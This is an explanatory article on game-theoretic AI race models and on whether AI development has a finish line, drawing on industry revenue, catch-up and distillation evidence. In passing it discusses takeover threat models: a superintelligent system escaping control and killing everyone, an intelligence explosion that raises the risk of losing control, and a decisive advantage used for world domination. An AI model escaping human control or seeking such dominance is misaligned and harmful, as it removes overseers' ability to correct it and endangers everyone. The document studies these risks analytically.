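# AI race models without a finish line or a single prize

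## The standard race model and what it assumes

A race model of AI development is a formal model in which competing developers trade safety against speed or performance. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers use such models to study why companies or states that all fear a disaster may still take risks that make one more likely. The best-known models assume a finish line, an event such as the creation of the first human-level AI that ends the competition, and a single prize that rivals cannot share or win later. Researchers usually conclude from these models that competitors will spend too little on safety. Critics object that AI companies earn money throughout development, that rivals catch up with the leader, and that the same firms compete again with each new generation of systems.

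The standard race model comes from the economics of patents. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays a sum up front for research, the payment buys a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date takes the whole prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, places current AI race models in this line of work. The assumptions of a finish line and a single prize are close to literally true for patents, since only one firm gets the patent and the contest for it then ends. Even for patents, the predictions depend on how research works. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that most earlier models predicted vigorous competition to the end because no firm in them could ever pull ahead. Once a firm can build a lead, a follower competes only if it has some way of jumping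 past the leader. AI race models add to the patent models the possibility that the winner's product may cause a disaster that hits every competitor.

### Capability, safety and the score

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

The model has n teams, each with a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

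μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. At μ = 1, the most capable team possible, working with total safety, only ties with the least capable team working with none. At μ = 5, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by neglecting safety.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much worse a rival's safe success is for the team than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

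The model uses the Nash equilibrium to predict what the teams will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes it stable, but not necessarily good for the competitors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both friends going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, even though in each case one of them would have preferred the other shop.

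In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, each team wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 if both choose total safety. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. Total safety on both sides is therefore not an equilibrium. The other team has the same incentive to cut safety, and Armstrong and colleagues describe the process as a ratchet that continues until neither team would gain by cutting safety further.

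### The result when nobody knows the capabilities

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

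- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The gain is therefore εes/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous. That costs ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so es/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives

s = μ/(en) if μ < en, and s = 1 if μ ≥ en.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

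The number of teams affects only the downside of cutting safety. A given cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has four rivals or one. But a team with four rivals wins less often, so its own recklessness matters less often, and it has less reason to be careful.

In this model, the only drawback of safety for a team is that it lowers the team's position in the race. If all teams raise their safety by the same amount, every score falls equally, the ranking stays the same, and the winner's AI is safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that, before anyone knows who is ahead, each team's expected payoff is the winner's expected safety multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n. This payoff rises linearly with safety, so teams that decided together would choose s = 1. With two teams at full enmity, each would then expect 0.5, compared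 with 0.25 in equilibrium. With five teams, the figures are 0.2 and 0.04.

Underinvestment in safety here refers to this gap, in which competitors put less effort into safety than they would if they decided together. The benchmark of total safety is extreme, and real firms deciding together might well stop short of it, because precautions are also expensive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that companies must pay for data curation, testing and research into social effects, and may have to give up lucrative systems altogether.

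### What the teams know about one another

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability x but not those of its rivals. The equilibrium safety level is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take the most risk, and the team with the highest capability always wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise. When two teams compete with μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level s equal to half its capability x. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of two thirds, so the winner's average safety is one third and the probability of disaster is two thirds.

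In the public-information case, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − Δ, which gives a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or total safety if Δ is at least e. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is e or more, the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) is added. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average gap is one third, and the risk is again two thirds.

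The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, their own included. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the other parameters. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which requires every team to be weak. With public information, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability. As skill comes to matter more, the chance that every team is weak falls much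 faster than the chance that the top two are close.

### Enmity and the size of the prize

Hostility between states is one source of enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add that enmity is also higher when the technology itself shifts power a great deal, because losing is then worse. Two bitter rivals that are each developing a somewhat better fighter jet have little reason to cut corners, because coming second does them little harm. So e already measures how close the race is to having a single prize. If the loser still does well out of the winner's success, enmity is low and there is less to race for.

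Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be, which the model's scale hides. Since a win counts as 1 and a disaster as 0, e is the loss from a rival's win divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured from one's own win. Roussel and colleagues want a model in which the harm from losing control can exceed the gain from a safe win, because otherwise losing control would count as no worse than submitting to the rival. Armstrong's version can represent such a case. If a safe win is worth 1, a rival's win 0 and a disaster −3, the loss from a rival's win is 1 and the loss from a disaster is 4, so enmity is 0.25. In the model, a team that dreads disaster therefore behaves like one that doesn't much mind losing.

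With two teams, enmity e = 0.25, μ = 1 and no information, the risk is zero. A team that cuts safety by ε gains 0.25ε and loses 0.5ε, so neither team does. The model therefore allows perfectly safe races even with one arrival date and one winner. This result depends on the teams having no information. At the same enmity, the risk is 47% with private information and 23% with public information. With private information, it stays above one third however small enmity becomes, as long as it is not exactly zero, because the scores then bunch so closely that a tiny cut in safety takes a team past many possible rivals.

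Bova and colleagues use this link between enmity and the prize to study the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI firms would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extreme profits. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize to causes whose success they value at 1 − d, where their own victory counts as 1 and d is defined like enmity, effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For example, if two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own victory, enmity falls to 0.5, and the risk drops from 50% to zero with no information and from 67% to 42% with public information. If they value the causes only half as much, the no-information risk drops only to 25%.

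### Five predictions

Armstrong and colleagues drew practical advice from their results, such as building trust between developers and encouraging teams to merge. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), makes these lessons conditional on whether the results persist in more realistic models. Five predictions can be checked in such models.

- Competitors underinvest in safety. They choose less of it than they would together, unless skill matters a great deal, enmity is low or a well-informed leader is far ahead.
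- More teams mean more risk. This holds with no information and with public information, but with private information it can reverse. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the private-information risk from 56% to 72% if μ = 1, and lowers it from 3% to about 1% if μ = 5. The more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. The basic prediction is still current in economics. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that split scarce resources between safety and the chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.
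- A more valuable win means more risk. In the model this is the effect of higher enmity.
- Close rivals mean more risk. With public information the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, and a leader ahead by e or more takes no risk at all.
- More information about capabilities means more risk. The prediction is firm only for the step from no information to some. Between private and public information the order already varies within the original model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge becomes the safer of the two when a small lead no longer settles who wins.

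### Six assumptions

The 2013 report mentions possible refinements, including uncertainty about capabilities, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Critics have focused on more basic features of the model.

- There is one arrival date. The game ends when the first AI exists, and all that remains is to see whether it is safe. Askell and colleagues note that much talk of AI races takes such an endpoint for granted, although the contest may instead be a perpetual one to stay ahead.
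- There is one winner. The highest score wins for certain, by however small a margin, and the losers never get another chance. Enmity can make losing less painful, but it cannot turn a loser into a later winner.
- Nobody earns revenue before or after the finish. Teams sell no weaker systems on the way, and success pays once. A disaster therefore destroys no existing business, and a team that slows down loses no customers.
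- Capabilities do not spread. Each team keeps the capability that chance gave it. Nobody learns from the leader's publications, copies its systems, hires its staff or steals its work, so a lead stays the same size until the end.
- Each team moves once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the model as a static game of once-and-for-all decisions. A team cannot watch a rival slow down and then slow down too, or threaten to speed up if the rival does. For that reason, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, observe, questions about whether firms can see and react to one another's restraint do not arise.
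- Only the winner creates risk. A losing team may have taken no precautions whatever, and this does no harm, because it never finishes its AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues start from the same assumption and then drop it, on the ground that real technology races often proceed through a series of tests, any of which can go wrong.

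## The claim that AI development has no finish line

In the standard model, the competition ends when the first AI arrives. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development has no such moment. The two American law professors were writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, against using a race with China as a reason to drop safety rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and compares the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which was a clear moment of victory.

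Arbel and Tokson argue that in military competition, a new weapon helps its owner only until other capable states build it too. A lead would become a lasting victory only if the leader used it to conquer its rival, to destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or to frighten it into permanent submission. They don't claim that this is impossible. They call it a war of domination and think that politicians who want one should say so openly.

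Knowledge also leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Sometimes rivals learn only that something works. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Competitors could still see that the approach was worth investing in, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

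In product markets, they expect users to switch between models according to cost and convenience, with little reason to pick the one everyone else uses. They are less certain about these markets, and allow that some developer might still find a lasting advantage. They think a lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other industry, and that governments should weigh it against the harms of unregulated development, as they do for medicines or cars.

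### Three meanings of a finish line

In the standard model, once the first AI arrives, rivals can no longer catch up, the danger is over because disaster has either struck or never will, and the game ends because nobody has another choice to make. "Finish line" can mean any of these, and in reality one could happen without the others.

Arbel and Tokson's arguments about copying and theft mostly concern whether rivals can catch up. Even if they can, a disaster could end the competition without a winner. If the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, escaped control and killed everyone, the competition would end even for a company that was a week from catching up. Arbel and Tokson accept this possibility, and they call a rush to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "a race toward a brick wall".

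A lasting lead would not end the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a harmless first artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be followed by a more powerful one that is harmful. A government could also prevent catastrophic misuse for years and then fail, once the technology or the people in charge had changed. So a state that no rival could ever overtake would still need to be careful with each new system, whereas in the standard model the winner's precautions matter only once.

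Competition might also continue after the danger has passed. Rivals could share reliable safety methods and still compete for customers for decades. If instead no lead lasts and the danger continues, the precautions of the companies behind the leader also matter, because those companies will build dangerous systems too. The standard model leaves out this risk.

### How a short lead could become permanent

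The most serious reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI could speed up AI research. Better AI systems could do better research, which would produce still better systems. AI researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion.

Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and the pace of progress doubles every three months. At first, the leader is ahead by about two months of progress at its starting pace. A year later, the follower is still three months behind, but the gap has grown to almost three years of progress at that starting pace. Copying the leader once kept the follower close, but may now give it systems that are already far out of date.

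The leader might use this gap to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the standard model, defines this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Rivals would only have to stay behind long enough for the leader to disable them, rather than forever, which is the exception that Arbel and Tokson allow. The dispute is about how long the gap would last and what the leader could do with it.

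In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

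These forecasts have changed quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they raised to about 75% in July. In February, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to hold progress back, leaving aside any boost from AI itself. A report on that boost did the most to change their minds.

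### The counter-reply and the evidence of 2026

Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, and that scaling up AI models already brings smaller gains for each extra unit of resources. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the limits, and note that China is strong in some of these areas, such as solar panel production, where it leads. If progress levels off, a rival that enters the same cycle of self-improvement later will catch up. In the example above, if both developers hit the same ceiling, the three-year gap closes within three months of the leader reaching it.

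The best evidence on whether progress is levelling off comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

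This counts against the claim that diminishing returns will soon stop the loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the report that strong diminishing returns have not appeared so far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by simple extrapolation that if the acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than messier work.

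The case for a hardware limit has held up better. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

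(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With a fixed supply of compute, doubling the research labour speeds up progress by only about 46%, so scarce hardware would slow the loop of AI improving AI without stopping it. It would also make catching up harder, because a rival that stole the leader's best model would still need enough chips to run it as a large team of researchers. A hardware limit therefore supports Arbel and Tokson's argument only if the rival has plenty of hardware.

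None of this evidence shows that the leader would pull away from its rivals. METR studied one company, and if AI speeds up research at every company, the followers accelerate too. Lifland and colleagues themselves think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that secrets are hard to keep. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

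### Whether winning would be worth it

Even if a decisive advantage is possible, the gains from racing for it may be smaller than supporters of racing believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any fixed level of capability would bring domination. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would need a wide lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing its models, sabotaging its data centres or, in the extreme case, attacking them with missiles. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even a very capable AI would need time to manufacture.

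An intelligence explosion could widen the gap quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems. If the leader did lose control, no state would have a decisive advantage, however far ahead its AI was.

They use a simple game to show how these doubts change the choice between racing and restraint. The numbers only rank the outcomes for one of two states.

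| Outcome for a state | View of those who favour racing | After adding the risks of a race | After also doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two versions, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the last version, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. On these numbers alone, a cautious government might race to be safe. The case for restraint therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

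Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes the race self-defeating. Such an advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene. Losing control is also most likely during a sudden leap. Nuclear-armed rivals that saw the leap coming would have a reason to attack before it was complete. Even a project that avoided both dangers would give its controllers enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman consider a threat to democracy.

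They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. This conclusion depends on governments understanding the dangers. A government that believes in the advantage but not in the risk of losing control would see a prize worth racing for.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that although many companies are building AI as fast as they can, this does not show that going fast is in their interest. Grace compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The title comes from another comparison, in which cities compete to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace thinks this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination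 as hopeless. Both arguments work only if racing is the best selfish strategy, and the fact that people are racing is not enough to show that it is.

### A model that keeps the finish line

Formal models of an AI race between states still often assume that only one state reaches the goal. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries develops AGI. Each country chooses between normal and accelerated development. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is below one half.

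The first country receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller than A but greater than zero because the second country can still adopt the technology. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. The model therefore has one winner but not strictly a single prize, since the loser also receives something.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, mutual caution is also an equilibrium. For example, with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, the gain is 2, and both countries accelerate. If the loser's payoff B rises to 8, the gain falls to 0.5 and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium,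 even though the race still has one winner.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries earn interim returns while they wait. "Once AGI is developed, the game ends", they write. When each country sticks to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round when both are cautious, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the first set of numbers, C must exceed F by more than 1 if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, but only by about 0.11 if the chance is one in ten. As the finish line recedes, the prize for crossing it matters less and the interim returns matter more. This helps safety only if caution pays at least as well along the way. If accelerating earns more in every round, countries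 will accelerate even when AGI is very far off.

### Acting on a belief in the prize

In every version of the RAND model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. Once one country accelerates, both face the added danger, so the other can't avoid it by staying cautious. Each country's belief about its rival can decide the outcome even if the belief is false.

A false belief that countries are racing can also cause them to race. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and responds by investing more, until the race both feared is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. They worried that states might start one by preparing for it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*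 (2025), Abiri describes how the fear that China or the United States will dominate AI leads policymakers in many countries to remove safeguards in the name of security.

Public statements are only weak evidence of belief because, as Arbel and Tokson note, a race is also a convenient excuse for companies that neglect safety. Belief in a decisive prize also does not always lead to haste. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect a superhuman AI researcher soon. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In the RAND model's terms, a country or company that believes in a large A may still hold back if it also believes in a large c.

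If people believe in the prize and play down the danger, the standard model can predict their behaviour even if its finish line does not exist. In that model, two teams with μ = 1, an enmity of 0.25 and no information run no risk. If both wrongly believe that losing would be as bad as a disaster, they behave as they would at full enmity and run a 50% risk. They may not learn from experience, because companies that expect recursive self-improvement can watch rivals catch up year after year and still believe that their next lead will last.

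## Revenue, changing leaders and the spread of capabilities

The AI industry's record from 2023 to late 2026 provides direct evidence on the critics' claims about revenue, changing leaders and the spread of capabilities, but most of it concerns released models.

### Income before any finish line

OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $1.6 billion in late 2023 to $3.4 billion by mid-2024, as Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*. It reached $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI then told investors that the figure for September 2026 was almost $50 billion, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. That is a thirtyfold rise in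 less than three years.

Anthropic grew even faster. The Next Web reported that its annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, overtaking OpenAI's for the first time. Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May. In October, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, which listed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended version added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

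Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the growth in Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters at 45%, which implies the table's split of first-half revenue between the first two quarters. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from the research firm Sacra, and its third-quarter figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

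| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion | about $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $6.7 billion | about $11.6 billion | $974 million profit |
| Third | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse than its operating results. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but $94 billion of that is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic had borrowed money through these notes, and their recorded value rose as the company became more valuable. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash during the first half.

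OpenAI's operating losses are much larger. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Sacra cites a projection that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI will spend $278 billion more than it takes in.

Some AI developers already earn revenue, contrary to the standard model's assumption that nobody earns anything before the finish. But OpenAI, at least, still depends on investors who expect far more income later.

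### The dispute over partner sales

OpenAI and Anthropic count some sales through cloud providers such as Microsoft differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice of method depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

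This difference caused some confusion in autumn 2026. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. The higher number came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted to compare the two companies using Anthropic's way of counting revenue.

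Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how partner sales are counted. If both companies count them in full, they were roughly level in September, with $70 billion for OpenAI and about $68 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that counting only its own share would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%. If both companies count only their own share, Anthropic led by more than $10 billion.

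### How much of the value rests on present income

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, and the company's value briefly rose above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's present income accounts for only about a tenth of the valuation at which it sold shares. If the company stopped growing but kept its best margin so far (an adjusted operating profit of 19% of revenue, in the second quarter), it would earn about $13 billion a year before tax at its third-quarter pace of sales. An investor who wants an 8% return would value a permanent income of that size at about $160 billion.

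The other nine tenths depend on growth, which doesn't require dominance. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 was based on its revenue growing more than tenfold, to $280 billion in 2030. Several companies could grow that much if the market becomes large enough.

Investors in Anthropic seem to expect more than growth under fierce competition. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026) sketch a future in which AI companies have no market power. In 2045, four leading companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1%, or $100 billion, as profit. If a company's profits rose steadily to that level and investors then paid 20 times its annual earnings, it would be worth about $850 billion today, assuming an 8% annual return. A price of $1.5 trillion implies that investors expect earlier profits or higher margins.

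Investors can value several rivals highly and still believe that only one will win. An investor who expects one of four companies to win a prize worth $6 trillion, but doesn't know which, would value each at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic connects its prospects to winning. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

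### How long leads last

OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google's researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company had huge amounts of money and computing power. Goldstein and Salib name four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point in the two or three years before their essay: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Arbel and Tokson describe the labs as changing places on the leaderboards every month.

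Commercial leads have lasted longer. OpenAI led in revenue until April 2026, more than three years after it released ChatGPT. Google's Gemini gained consumer market share throughout 2025, and ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of that year, as The Decoder reported.

Anthropic's position soon looked less secure too. Its revenue rose by about 150% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. By August, SpaceX and Meta were also among the companies that had broken into the leading group, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026).

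These changes contradict the assumption that a lead stays the same size until the end. They don't show that a race has no end, because competitors can also swap places many times before a finish line. A company's rank on a leaderboard also doesn't show how large its lead is, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores approach 100%. A company in second place may also not have released its best model yet.

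### How quickly rivals catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the best closed models after about six months, according to Goldstein and Salib. They expect this to continue for two reasons. First, capability rises slowly with computing power, so a company can come close to the leader's results while spending a small fraction as much. Second, they cite an Epoch AI estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for about $125 million in two years.

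Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model of late 2024. DeepSeek trained it for just over $5 million, whereas OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price.

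AI is also becoming much cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model and, in August, $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

Competition explains part of the fall in prices. In 2026, customers seeking to save money turned to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, and prices for leading US models fell by almost a quarter within weeks that summer, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI cut the price of one model, Terra, by 80%. A company can therefore charge a high price for a new capability only until cheaper rivals match it.

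Rivals also copy models through distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies gained. But DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes, which suggests its training data included output from OpenAI's models.

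US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips, have not kept Chinese models out of the market. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American lead once rested largely on chips, data and capital, and that OpenAI's o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Chinese companies might still have been closer to the frontier without the controls.

A lag of six months supports the claim that capabilities spread, but it is an incomplete measure of a lead, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress accelerates. The estimate also compares open models only with released ones, so it leaves out any models the leaders use only internally.

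### The case for a lasting advantage

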